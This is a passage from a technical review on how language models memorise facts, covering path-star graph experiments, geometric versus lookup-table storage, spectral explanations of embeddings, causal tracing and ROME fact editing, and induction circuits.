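The main evidence comes from a path-finding task that Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* to make ordinary language-model training fail. Their *path-star* graph has a central node with $k$ separate arms, each a chain of nodes. The prompt lists all links in random order and names the centre and the far end of one arm. The model has to write out the path from the centre to that end.

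For a graph with two arms, 8→3→5 and 8→6→1, the prompt might list the links 3→5, 8→6, 6→1 and 8→3 and ask for the path from 8 to 5. The hard part is choosing 3 over 6. The easiest method is to work backwards from 5, since the only link into it comes from 3.

Ordinary training gives the model a shortcut. When it learns to predict the 5, its input already contains the correct answer up to that point, "8, 3", so it only has to find the link that starts with 3 and copy the other end. The same shortcut works for every node except the one right after the centre, so the loss on those nodes soon falls to almost zero. So does their gradient, which might otherwise have taught the model to trace the path backwards. The remaining signal comes from the first step, where the model gets no credit for tracing only part of the path.

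Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several models on 200,000 such graphs. The models included a pretrained GPT-2 and Mamba, which doesn't use attention. They fitted the training data perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they picked the right arm about once in $k$ attempts, no better than guessing. When given a random first step, they almost always followed that arm to its end, as expected if they had learned the shortcut. But the same networks learned the task when they had to write the path in reverse, from the goal to the centre. Replacing the visible part of the answer with dummy tokens during training also worked on some of the easier graphs, but on most graphs the models trained this way couldn't fit the training data.

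Several later training methods solve the task. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reproduced the failure on a small star graph and got better results from models that learned to predict several tokens at once. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), models that also learned to predict their own next internal state found close to 100% of the paths. Diffusion models, which can fill in an answer in any order, were nearly perfect in *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026), although some training runs got stuck. Since the networks can solve the task, the obstacle is the training signal.

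### The same task with the graph in the weights

Noroozizadeh and colleagues took the graph out of the prompt and drew all their examples from one large, fixed path-star graph. Some training examples cover a single link, giving the model one node and asking for a neighbour. Together, these examples cover every link in both directions. Other examples give the end of an arm and ask for the path from the centre. Only 75% of the arms appear in path examples. The test uses the remaining arms, for which the model was trained only on the individual links.

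In a graph with 10,000 arms, a random guess at the first step is right 0.01% of the time. Transformers with 12 layers predicted the first step with up to 100% accuracy on held-out arms, in graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. Accuracy was lower on some graphs but always far above chance. Mamba also succeeded.

With the graph in the weights, the models learned the nodes of each path in no particular order. If the shortcut had been harder to learn in this setting, so that the later nodes continued to provide a useful signal, the models should have learned each path from its end backwards, as models trained with dummy tokens did when the graph was in the prompt. Noroozizadeh and colleagues then removed the later nodes from the training signal and trained only on the links and the first steps. The models still predicted the first step on held-out arms.

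The links had to appear in both directions. Models that had memorised only the links pointing away from the centre did badly at writing the path in either direction. Models that had memorised only the links pointing towards the centre could write many paths backwards, which takes just one recall after another, but failed to write them forwards. This may be the reversal curse, models' tendency to recall a fact only in the direction they learned it. The missing links might harm the embeddings or only the recall. In tiny graphs, links in one direction were enough to produce a geometry.

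The embeddings suggest how the models find the first step. The embedding of an arm's last node was more similar to that of the first node on the same arm than to those of first nodes on other arms, and this also held for held-out arms. If all nodes on an arm cluster around a common vector, the model can skip the chain of lookups and choose the centre's neighbour whose embedding is closest to the goal's. It can learn this rule from the training arms, and the rule carries over to the held-out arms because memorising the links has already put their nodes into clusters.

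Frozen embeddings can't form clusters. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues froze the embeddings and trained the rest of the transformer as before, the model failed to learn the task in 50,000 passes through the data.

In a harder version of the graph, every node on the way to the goal branches in two, so the model has to choose at each step. Transformers did better than chance on this version as well, but the task was much harder when the test paths came from branches that contained no training paths.

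### Could a local store do this?

Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue that a purely local store cannot explain these results. In such a store, the embeddings are arbitrary and the weights hold only links, so the model would have to look up the node before the goal, then the node before that, and so on back to the first step, all before writing anything. This would take four lookups in a row in the graph with 50,000 nodes and eight in the longest arms they tested.

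By definition, a model with a local store would need this chain. The next premise is that training doesn't teach it. When earlier models succeeded with graphs stored in their weights, they had some help, such as short paths to practise on, training on every step of the path, or test paths that overlapped with training paths. Here the paths all have the same length, the arms are separate, and in the strictest experiment the path examples train the model only on the first step. The link examples still help by teaching each individual lookup the chain requires, but they don't teach the model to use the result of one lookup as the input to the next without writing it down.

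The weakest premise is that gradient descent can't find such a chain unaided. Bachmann and Nagarajan's intuition is that if a task takes $\ell$ steps and each could be any of $c$ operations, there are $c^{\ell}$ possible combinations. Ten operations and eight steps give 100 million. If every combination but the right one does equally badly, the loss can't guide the search, and learning takes exponential time. They prove this assuming that one wrong operation ruins the answer. But the weights of a real network change gradually, and a partly correct chain might lower the loss a little.

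Most other proofs of hardness show only that a large class of functions contains some that are hard to learn, so a particular function could still be easy, as Noroozizadeh and colleagues acknowledge. Recent proofs do cover one fixed function, the parity of a list of bits (whether the number of ones is odd). They imply that composing facts from the prompt is hard for gradient descent, but nobody has extended them to facts in the weights. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that learning can succeed for graphs in the prompt, with layers that can double the length of path they cover. However, its inputs include chain-of-thought tokens, so it is not a clear counterexample for models that get no help with intermediate steps.

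Success at path-finding alone therefore doesn't rule out a local store. The measured embeddings are better evidence, since a purely local store would leave them arbitrary. The failure with frozen embeddings also fits the argument, but it was observed in only one network design and one range of training settings.

### Four explanations for the geometry

Both stores fit the links, so something in training must favour the geometric one. Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested four possible reasons and found evidence against each.

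**Practice at reasoning.** The geometry doesn't require practice at reasoning, since it also appeared in models trained only on single links. It was usable in those models too. When one later trained on first steps, it briefly reached high accuracy on held-out arms before deteriorating. Path examples might still encourage the geometry, because they reward the model for connecting distant nodes.

Lack of room in the weights doesn't explain why a model would use a geometry instead of a table of links, because the table would fit. Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue this by estimating that a network with $d \approx 400$ has room for about $d^2 = 160{,}000$ links, while the graph with 50,000 nodes has about 100,000, counting both directions. Their estimate doesn't establish the conclusion, since it is too generous for a single matrix. By the formula for random embeddings, a matrix with $d = 384$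 can hold only about 8,200 facts. But with hidden layers of the usual width, the MLPs in 12 layers have some 14 million parameters, which is enough for the links' roughly 1.6 million bits.

Experiments on tiny graphs give more direct evidence. A network with one matrix between its embeddings and unembeddings memorised every link when the embeddings were frozen, so it was able to store the links locally. When the embeddings were trainable, the same network developed a geometry that reflected the whole graph. It did so even with $d = 512$ for a ring of 15 items, and without *weight decay* (a penalty on large weights) or *dropout* (randomly switching off parts of the network during training).

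Ease of learning doesn't seem to explain why gradient descent settles on a geometry rather than a lookup table. On the tiny graphs, a geometry took 100 to 200 steps to appear, while a wide network with frozen embeddings needs only two steps to learn the table.

The two don't always develop in this order. In *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026), a small model had a clear global arrangement by step 700, before it had fully learned the data at around step 1,000. The arrangement then partly decayed over 500,000 steps. The model learned categories, which let it predict combinations it hadn't seen, so it could benefit from a global arrangement early on, unlike a model learning a list of arbitrary links.

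Training often favours simple solutions, but for sparse graphs a geometric embedding is no simpler than a table of links. A table stores a neighbour's identity for each link, and a path-star graph has almost exactly as many links as nodes. With 10,000 arms of five nodes each, an identity takes $\log_2 10{,}000 + \log_2 5 \approx 15.6$ bits, so the table needs about that many bits per node. A geometric embedding needs about $\log_2 10{,}000$ coordinates per node to keep the arms apart, with $\log_2 5$ bits for each coordinate, or about 31 bits per node, ignoring constant factors.

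The two stores also need weights of about the same size. The table's weights can be up to twice as large if it has to contain both directions of every link, but a geometry also formed on tiny graphs when the links were given in only one direction. Other measures of simplicity, such as how sensitive the loss is to small changes in the weights, remain possible explanations for the geometry.

None of the four is necessary for a geometry, but the training settings matter a great deal. On the ring of 15 items, Noroozizadeh and colleagues checked where the links were stored by removing every part of the middle matrix that connected one direction of the embedding space to another. After training from small starting embeddings at a learning rate of 0.01, neighbours still outscored all other items by at least 7.87. After training from embeddings about 50 times larger at a rate of 0.0001, some neighbours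 scored below other items, and the embeddings had stayed nearly orthogonal. This was a local store, even though the embeddings were free to move. A higher learning rate, strong weight decay or dropout made the result more geometric again. Capacity and regularisation can therefore still help determine which store a model ends up with.

### How single links can produce distances

To find out where the information about distant items comes from, Noroozizadeh and colleagues studied the smallest model that can learn a geometry, a version of Node2Vec, which turns the nodes of a graph into vectors. Each item has one embedding, used as both input and output, and the score of $y$ given $x$ is $e_y^{\top} e_x$. The model has no matrix between the two embeddings that could store a lookup table. It trains on single links with the usual softmax loss.

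In this model, the embeddings tend towards the main *eigenvectors* of the graph. An eigenvector assigns a number to each item so that adding up the numbers of an item's neighbours gives its own number times a constant, the eigenvalue. On the ring of six there are four kinds. The numbers can be the same everywhere, rise and fall once around the ring, rise and fall twice, or alternate between $+1$ and $-1$. The table of links $A$ is the sum of their contributions:

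| Pattern | Eigenvalue | Same item | 1 link apart | 2 links apart | 3 links apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| One wave | 1 | 1/3 | 1/6 | −1/6 | −1/3 |
| Two waves | −1 | −1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | −1/3 |
| Alternating | −2 | −1/3 | 1/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 |
| Sum | | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The row for one wave is the circle from before, at a third of the size. The other rows cancel the information about distance and leave only the local links. A model that keeps the one-wave pattern and drops the two below it therefore has the distances, though it only ever trained on links. (The constant pattern adds the same amount to every score, so it doesn't affect the ranking.)

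We can see the same thing by counting routes. If each item also has a link to itself, the four eigenvalues become 3, 2, 0 and −1. The table that counts four-step routes between items has the fourth powers of these as its eigenvalues, namely 81, 16, 0 and 1, so the single wave accounts for nearly everything apart from the constant.

Gradient descent drops the other patterns by itself. If the columns of $E$ are the embeddings, one training step is

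$$E \leftarrow E + \eta\, E C, \qquad C = \bar A + \bar A^{\top} - P - P^{\top},$$

where $\bar A$ is the table of links with each item's entries divided by its number of neighbours, and $P$ contains the probabilities that the model currently gives. On the ring, $C = A - 2P$. Suppose that the embeddings start out long and nearly orthogonal, so that each item predicts itself and $P$ is close to the identity matrix. The eigenvalues of $C$ are then 0, −1, −3 and −4. At a step size of 0.1, ten steps with this $C$ would shrink the single wave to 35% of its size, the double wave to 3%, and the alternating pattern to less than 1%.

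As the embeddings start to overlap, $P$ spreads out and the eigenvalues of $C$ change. The eigenvalue for the single wave reaches zero when the squared length of each embedding is about 1.16, and this pattern stops shrinking. The model then gives each neighbour a probability of about 22%, the item itself 39%, and the other three items 17% in total. The eigenvalues for the remaining two patterns are still negative, so those patterns continue to shrink.

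Earlier theories of such models assumed a narrow embedding, a penalty on large weights, or training on longer routes. Noroozizadeh and colleagues used none of these. Their embeddings had $d = 100$ dimensions, far more than the number of nodes in their graphs, but the embeddings for a ring still ended up in two dimensions.

The ring suggests that using one vector as both input and output constrains the model. A table of scores computed this way can't have negative eigenvalues, but two of the patterns in $A$ do. The loss is convex in the scores, and where training stops, adding any amount of the two missing patterns would raise it, so no weight-tied model of any width can do better on this ring. A model with separate unembeddings could keep lowering its loss.

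Models with separate unembeddings or more layers use the negative patterns. In some of these models, neighbours are far apart and items two links apart are close together, as in the alternating pattern. This lowers each item's score with itself, which a model needs to do if no item links to itself in the data. Adding self-links to the training data mostly removed the alternating pattern.

### What the spectral account leaves open

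The argument is only partly a proof because it assumes that the softmax leaves the eigenvectors of the score table unchanged. The symmetry of a ring guarantees this, but for irregular graphs Noroozizadeh and colleagues observed it only approximately and couldn't derive it. In some graphs, the constant pattern would also take over if training continued long enough and make all items alike.

A larger gap is that the two-layer model cannot store an ordinary lookup table, so it can't explain why deeper networks learn a geometry when they could use either. Transformer embeddings were also noticeably less orderly than Node2Vec's. Noroozizadeh and colleagues conjecture that transformers mix lookup tables with geometric storage, and that better training could make them more geometric.

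Depth could be part of the reason this geometry appears. Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, studied deep linear networks trained with the softmax loss and no penalty on the weights. The inputs were orthogonal, as tokens are before the embedding layer. Training came to favour matrices with few independent directions, because these pass signals through many layers more efficiently. But greater width pushed randomly initialised networks towards more directions, which makes it harder to explain why the geometry should appear in very wide networks.

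### Inferring facts that are missing

*Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation, from a study of how models draw conclusions from new facts. If a model learns that Alice lives in Paris and speaks French, and that Raul lives in Paris, it may answer that Raul speaks French, though no training example includes this.

Huang and colleagues trained a one-layer attention model on 80 subjects with 20 pairs of facts and conclusions. Each pair applied to four subjects, but the training data included the conclusion for only one of them. In one version of the model, the matrix $W_{OV}$, which attention applies to the vectors it moves, was the product of two trainable matrices, as in real transformers. In the other, it was a single trainable matrix, a common simplification in theoretical work. Both versions can represent the same functions and both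 fitted the training data, but only the version with two matrices predicted the missing conclusions.

A small table shows why. Give it a column each for Alice and Raul, and a row each for living in Paris and speaking French. Three entries are 1, and Raul's French is unknown:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & x \end{pmatrix}.$$

Gradient descent on a single matrix favours solutions with a small sum of squared entries, which here gives $x = 0$. When the matrix is a product of two factors, gradient descent favours a small *nuclear norm*, the sum of the singular values. For this table the nuclear norm is lowest at $x = 1$, where it is 2, compared with $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$ at $x = 0$. The factored model therefore fills in that Raul speaks French.

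In the full problem, Huang and colleagues prove that the right conclusion beats every wrong answer by at least $\sqrt{m_1/m_2}$ or 1, whichever is smaller. For each pair, $m_1$ is the number of subjects whose conclusion the model saw, and $m_2$ is the number whose conclusion it didn't. When $m_1 = 1$ and $m_2 = 3$, the margin is at least about 0.58. With a single matrix, the right conclusion only ties with the wrong ones. The proof treats the attention weights as fixed.

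The same preference produces false conclusions. If the people in the training data who live in Paris happen to code in Java, the model will infer that Raul, who also lives in Paris, does too. Huang and colleagues tested this in five language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. For real pairs of city and language, the right language averaged at most 0.13 places from the top of a list of ten candidates. For invented pairs, such as a sport and a type of music, the answer that fitted the pattern also usually ranked near the top. The exceptions included Qwen-2-7B on cities with swapped languages, where that answer averaged 4.55 places from the top, about what random ordering would give.

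Noroozizadeh and colleagues object that this can't explain geometric memory, because a model that trains on every link has no missing entries to fill in. They concede that the preference could still matter, since the data determine which scores should be higher but not their exact values. The ring of six supports their objection. Suppose each item's neighbours must score at least 1 higher than everything else, including the item itself. Among score tables with the ring's symmetry, the one with the smallest nuclear norm is the table of links minus a constant. Items two and three links apart still get equal scores, so a preference for a small nuclear norm doesn't produce the circle. But it would spread the links over two sets of learned vectors, which counts as geometric under the broader definition.

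### From small graphs to language

All the path-finding results come from artificial graphs with one token per node and a single kind of link. The networks that memorised a graph in their weights were small or medium-sized and had not been pretrained on text. Noroozizadeh and colleagues do not know how far the results extend to other graphs, larger models or facts in ordinary sentences.

Word embeddings provide some support for the spectral account in natural language. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) built word vectors from the main eigenvectors of a table of which words occur together. For the names of organisms, these eigenvectors separated the branches of the biological family tree, as the theory predicted. But regularities in text make such an arrangement useful, so this result doesn't explain why models also develop a geometry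 for arbitrary links.

Large models follow chains of facts less easily. In *ImplicitHop* (2026), three of them (DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron) answered 37–64% of two-hop questions from memory without writing out any steps, and at most 12% of questions with four or more hops, although they knew each individual fact. If their embeddings contain a map of these facts, it is too coarse to answer such questions, or the models can't use it well enough. These questions are also harder than the path-star task because each hop has its own relation, so knowing that two items are close isn't enough.

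There is also no clear way to tell the two kinds of storage apart in a deep network, because a model can have orderly embeddings and still keep exact links in its MLPs. The difference would matter when editing facts, since moving an item in a geometric store to fit a new link changes its distance to everything else.

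## What pretrained language models show about stored facts

The idea that MLPs store facts like a lookup table gained support from experiments on models trained on real text. Those experiments and later ones suggest a mix of the two pictures. MLPs supply much of the information, but they supply many facts about a subject at once, in a single vector. Similar subjects can also share part of their storage. Most of the evidence comes from models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, which are far smaller than the leading models.

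### Hidden units as memory entries

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, treated each hidden unit of an MLP as a memory entry, with its row in the first matrix as the key and its row in the second as the value. They examined a 16-layer model with 4,096 hidden units per layer, trained on Wikipedia articles. For 160 randomly chosen units, they collected the 25 passages that activated each unit most and asked graduate students to look for patterns in them.

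The students found at least one pattern for every unit. One unit in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) supports this way of reading units. It compares them with sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks that split a model's internal vectors into more readable parts, and reports that those parts are only slightly easier to interpret than the units.

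The values matched their keys less well. For each unit, Geva and colleagues checked whether the token its value scored highest was the next token in the passage that activated the unit most. This almost never happened in the lower ten layers, and happened at most 3.5% of the time in the upper ones. The upper-layer rate is thousands of times higher than chance, but far too low for a simple table with one prediction per unit. A typical input activated hundreds of units in each layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top-scoring token was not the top-scoring token of any single unit. The patterns were also mostly phrases and topics, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a model stores someone's birthplace.

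### Tracing a fact and overwriting it

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used *causal tracing* to look for individual facts in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model. They ran the model on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and saved its internal vectors. They then ran it again with noise added to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which usually made the answer wrong. Finally, they repeated the noisy run while restoring some of the saved vectors to measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" came back.

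Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring only the layer 15 running vector at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of its name.

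They tested this by overwriting facts with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which treats the MLP's second matrix, $V^{\top}$, as a linear associative memory. Here the key is the whole hidden vector $k = \sigma(Wx)$ instead of a single unit's row. Let $k_*$ be the key at the last token of the subject's name. Gradient descent finds an output vector $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer, and the edit then adds one outer product to the matrix:

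$$V^{\top} \leftarrow V^{\top} + (v_* - V^{\top} k_*)\,\frac{(C^{-1} k_*)^{\top}}{k_*^{\top} C^{-1} k_*} .$$

The new matrix returns exactly $v_*$ for $k_*$. The matrix $C$ records which directions are common among keys from ordinary text, and $C^{-1}$ makes the edit rely less on those directions. After such edits, GPT-2 XL assigned a higher probability to the new, false answer than to the true one in nearly every case, and in 96.4% of cases when the prompt was reworded.

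A successful edit doesn't prove that the fact was stored where the edit was made. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced 652 facts in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J and edited them with ROME at various layers. If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, edits should work best there. However, the correlation between the tracing result and the edit's success was slightly negative ($-0.13$) at the layer ROME normally uses and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

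Low correlations are less surprising when almost every edit succeeds, because little variation is left to explain. But the correlations were also low for other editing methods and other measures of success, such as the effect on similar subjects. Tracing was hardly more useful for choosing where to erase or strengthen a fact.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override the contributions of other layers, since every layer adds to the same running vector. Many layers could store a given fact, even if only some do. Tracing still gives useful evidence about which token matters, because ROME works better at the subject's last token than at other tokens. ROME's success shows that an MLP can be used as an associative memory, but it is weak evidence about where the model stored the original fact.

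### Collecting attributes and selecting one

In "The Space Needle is in downtown", the name comes before the relation. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the key at the end of the name can't depend on whether the sentence goes on to mention the building's city, height or architect. A lookup at this point has to return information that could serve many possible continuations.

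In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) found evidence that this happens. They studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using about 1,200 prompts that each model answered correctly, and described recall in three steps.

Early MLP layers add information about the subject to the running vector at the last token of its name. Geva and colleagues scored every token in the vocabulary against this vector and took the top 50. By the later layers, nearly half of these tokens were words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. For Iron Man, the top tokens included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". When they scored the vocabulary against the average of the name's input embeddings instead, the share was 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J. Switching off ten consecutive early MLP layers in GPT-2 XL reduced the share in a later layer by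 about 88%, while switching off attention layers reduced it by less than 30%.

Next, information about the relation reaches the end of the prompt. Geva and colleagues established the order by blocking the last position from attending to particular words in a few layers at a time. Blocking the words outside the subject's name lowered the answer's probability by 35–45%. Blocking the subject's name in later layers lowered it by up to 60%.

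Finally, attention extracts the answer from the subject's vector. In 68.2% of the prompts, at least one attention layer of GPT-2 XL made an update to the last position that favoured the model's eventual answer over every other token. MLP layers did so in 31.3%. The answer had ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so attention did more than copy the highest-ranked token. In 30% of these extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39% in GPT-J, the weights of some attention head linked a token of the subject's name to the answer, so attention seems to store some of the facts itself.

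Some of these measurements are rough. The unembeddings are meant for vectors from the last layer, so scoring earlier vectors against them can miss information stored in another form. This may make the input embeddings seem to hold less information than they do. Also, a word from a Wikipedia passage about Iron Man isn't necessarily a fact about him.

The three steps resemble the construction of Ravfogel and colleagues, except that in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J most of the answers come from MLPs instead of the embedding table. These MLPs could still work as a lookup table, but one that has an entry for each subject instead of each fact, with many answers combined in the entry's value.

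### Reading the answers with linear maps

Researchers can also use linear maps to look for such combined vectors in pretrained models. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2023) replaced part of the model's computation for each relation with a linear map plus a constant. They estimated each map from the model's derivatives on a few examples. The map took the subject's vector as input and approximated the final vector from which the model predicts its answer.

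For most relations, the linear approximation agreed with the model more often than random guessing would. The relation between a company and its chief executive was a clear exception. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method agreed with its answers more than 6% of the time. The model must have obtained these answers in a nonlinear way.

Ravfogel and colleagues ran a harder test, predicting the unembedding of the answer's first token directly from the subject's vector. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4, with data covering 4,610 subjects and 42 relations. For each relation and layer, they fitted a *probe*, here a linear map plus a constant, on 80% of the subjects and tested it on the rest. The probe had to pick the right token from the entire vocabulary.

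The table gives averages over the five models. The first two columns show the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

| Subjects | Input embeddings | Best layer | Right answer first, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.44 | 0.69 | 63% |
| Companies | 0.39 | 0.58 | 52% |
| Buildings | 0.37 | 0.56 | 47% |
| Programming languages | 0.45 | 0.55 | 48% |
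| Films | 0.29 | 0.44 | 38% |

Later layers did better in every category, but the best layer varied. The last layer was best in 11 of the 25 combinations of model and category, while in four the best layer was less than a third of the way through the network. Picking the best layer after seeing the scores inflates the figures slightly.

Because Claude, a language model, had compiled these facts, Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the test on T-REx, a dataset that links Wikipedia text to a database of facts. They tested each model only on facts it could recall, meaning that the first token of the right answer was among its top three predictions. In the best layer, the probes ranked the right answer first in 53–55% of cases for Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B. Always giving the most common answer would have been right in only 14–18% of cases. The scores peaked about three quarters of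 the way through all three models. They also varied widely between relations. In Llama-3.2-1B, they ranged from 85% for the languages a person speaks to 30% for place of birth.

These results are correlational. Ravfogel and colleagues did not repeat their editing experiments on the pretrained models, so these models may not use the information that the probes found. A person's name can also reveal the country of birth, which was among the easiest relations for the probes in Qwen3-14B. A probe that has learned which kinds of names go with which countries can do better than always guessing the most common answer, without reading any stored fact about the person. The small models, which were trained on random facts, are therefore stronger evidence that answers are stored in vectors than the large ones are.

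### How much the keys overlap

The lookup-table picture makes a prediction about edits that doesn't depend on probes: the less two subjects' keys overlap, the less an edit to one should affect the other. After a ROME edit, the MLP's output for any other key $k$ changes by

$$(v_* - v_{\text{old}})\,\frac{k_*^{\top} C^{-1} k}{k_*^{\top} C^{-1} k_*},$$

where $v_{\text{old}}$ is the previous output for the edited subject. Without the correction $C$, and with keys of equal length, the fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two keys. A cosine of 0.04 passes on 4% of the change, and a cosine of 0.5 passes on half.

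Gupta, Sindhu and Anumanchipalli (2025) measured these angles in GPT-2 XL, Pythia and Llama2-7B in *How Linearly Associative Are Memories in Large Language Models?*. Keys from randomly chosen tokens were close to orthogonal, but keys from the tokens of subjects' names, which are the ones that matter for factual recall, overlapped considerably more. Gupta and colleagues warn that editing one fact may therefore change related ones. Measuring only random tokens would underestimate this risk.

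The overlap seems small in newer models, at least on average. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (Liu, Si and colleagues, 2026) reports an average cosine of 0.04 between different subjects' keys in Qwen2.5-7B and about 0.11 in Llama-3.1-8B. The paper describes such keys as orthogonal, but the cosines of random vectors average zero, so even these figures suggest that the keys have something in common. For the same subject in differently worded prompts, the cosine was 0.88 to 0.92 in Qwen2.5-7B, which explains why an edit can carry over to new wordings.

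An average also hides the pairs of keys most likely to cause errors. The keys for "iPhone 11" and "iPhone 16" had a cosine of about 0.5. When Liu and colleagues edited Qwen2.5-7B to output that Elon Musk released the iPhone 16, it also output that he released the iPhone 11. This happened with and without the correction $C$.

A few close neighbours can also reduce capacity. *TANSAR* (2026) describes a simulation with artificial keys in 1,024 dimensions, each assigned to one of 64 topics. Two keys had an expected cosine of 0.34 if they shared a topic and 0.04 if they didn't, so the average absolute cosine was only 0.047. With random keys, a plain sum of outer products could hold 257 items before the typical interference reached half the length of a stored value. With keys grouped by topic, it could hold only 58. Subtracting the part that all keys had in common raised this to 101. Training could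 compensate for some of the overlap, but an average cosine near zero doesn't guarantee that items are stored independently.

### What else an edit changes

Editing one fact in a model mostly leaves facts about other subjects unchanged if the method is designed for this. Meng and colleagues tested each edit on similar subjects for which the old answer was still correct. GPT-2 XL gave the correct answer a higher probability than the edit's false one in 78.1% of these cases before editing and 75.4% after a ROME edit. In GPT-J, the figure fell from 83.0% to 78.9%. Ordinary training on the new fact, restricted to one layer, lowered the figure much further, to 40.4% in GPT-2 XL and 10.3% in GPT-J. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL still gave the physicist Robert Millikan's field as astronomy, but after the same edit with two other methods, it described him as a medical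 scientist.

This supports the idea that models store facts about different subjects separately. However, the test compares only two answers, so it would miss an edit that made the model give a third.

Different facts about one subject are harder to keep separate. In ROME, the facts about Apple's chief executive and its headquarters share a key, because the key depends only on the name "Apple". Editing both facts therefore requires a single value that produces both new answers. Liu and colleagues measured how much random noise they could add to such a value before the new answers became unreliable. In Qwen2.5-7B, that noise had an average length of 92.9 after an edit to one fact, but only 23.3 after edits to several facts about the same subject.

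Rephrasing the original statement as a question or an instruction shifted the edited output by 26.1 on average, which exceeds the value's tolerance. According to Liu and colleagues, this is why models with several such edits can complete the statements used for editing but often fail when asked about the same facts. Replacing $C$ with the identity matrix reduced the shift to 17.4. Their method, which makes this replacement, preserved unrelated facts about as well as the method it builds on (71.9 versus 72.0). This fits the low average overlap between subjects.

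An edit also doesn't delete the old fact. *Keys to Robust Edits* (2024) points out that the original matrix remains in the sum and that the new term only counteracts its output. Suppose a reworded prompt produces a slightly different key, for which the old matrix would still return $v_{\text{old}}$ but only 70% of the edit applies. The output is then 30% old value and 70% new value, and the model may still give the old answer. This is a particular problem when an edit is meant to remove dangerous or private information.

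Many recent methods nevertheless assume the same model of storage. *Balancing Knowledge Updates* (2025) and *MuEdit* (2026) describe the MLP's second matrix as a map from keys to values. The assumption is useful for designing edits even where it is only approximately true.

If the arrangement of a model's internal vectors reflects how facts are related, an edit could also damage that arrangement. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) calls this damage "representation shattering" and studies it in a small model trained on an artificial network of facts. In the model's first MLP, prompts with the same answer in one part of that network of facts had similar keys and values, while an unrelated fact had a clearly different key and value. The MLP could therefore work as a lookup table even though its keys were not arbitrary. In such a table, an edit affects the most closely related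 entries first.

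## How a model finds a fact in the prompt

If the prompt states a fact, the weights don't need to contain it, but the model still has to pick it out from the rest of the text. It does this mostly with attention heads. The simplest arrangement that researchers have found is the *induction circuit*, which uses two heads in different layers. The earlier head marks each token with the identity of the token before it. The later head finds a token whose mark matches the current token and copies that marked token.

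### Copying what came next

The prompt "Anna Rome Ben Oslo Anna" gives two people's birthplaces using only names and cities, and the model should continue it with "Rome". The version of the circuit that Bietti and colleagues worked out does this as follows.

In the first layer, each position attends to the one before it and adds $M e$ to its running vector, where $e$ is the embedding of the previous token and $M$ is the head's matrix $W_{OV}$. If $M$ is random, $M e_{\text{Anna}}$ is nearly orthogonal to $e_{\text{Anna}}$ and to all other embeddings, so the model can distinguish "this is Anna" from "this comes after Anna". The running vectors are then as follows (the prompt also begins with a start token).

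| Token | Running vector after the first layer |
|---|---|
| Anna | $e_{\text{Anna}} + M e_{\text{start}}$ |
| Rome | $e_{\text{Rome}} + M e_{\text{Anna}}$ |
| Ben | $e_{\text{Ben}} + M e_{\text{Rome}}$ |
| Oslo | $e_{\text{Oslo}} + M e_{\text{Ben}}$ |
| Anna | $e_{\text{Anna}} + M e_{\text{Oslo}}$ |

In the second layer, an attention head compares the last position with every position through the matrix $\sum_k e_k (M e_k)^{\top}$, which links each token to its own mark. The last token is "Anna", so the only match is the mark $M e_{\text{Anna}}$ on "Rome". That position scores 1 and the others score about 0. If the head multiplies the scores by 10 before the softmax, "Rome" gets 99.98% of the attention. The head's output matrix, in effect $\sum_k u_k e_k^{\top}$, then turns $e_{\text{Rome}}$ into $u_{\text{Rome}}$ and removes the mark. If the prompt ended in "Ben", the same matrices would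 return "Oslo".

One layer isn't enough for this. Bietti and colleagues trained ordinary small transformers on text with such pairs. The two-layer models predicted 95% to over 99% of the repeated pairs correctly, while the one-layer models predicted about 55%.

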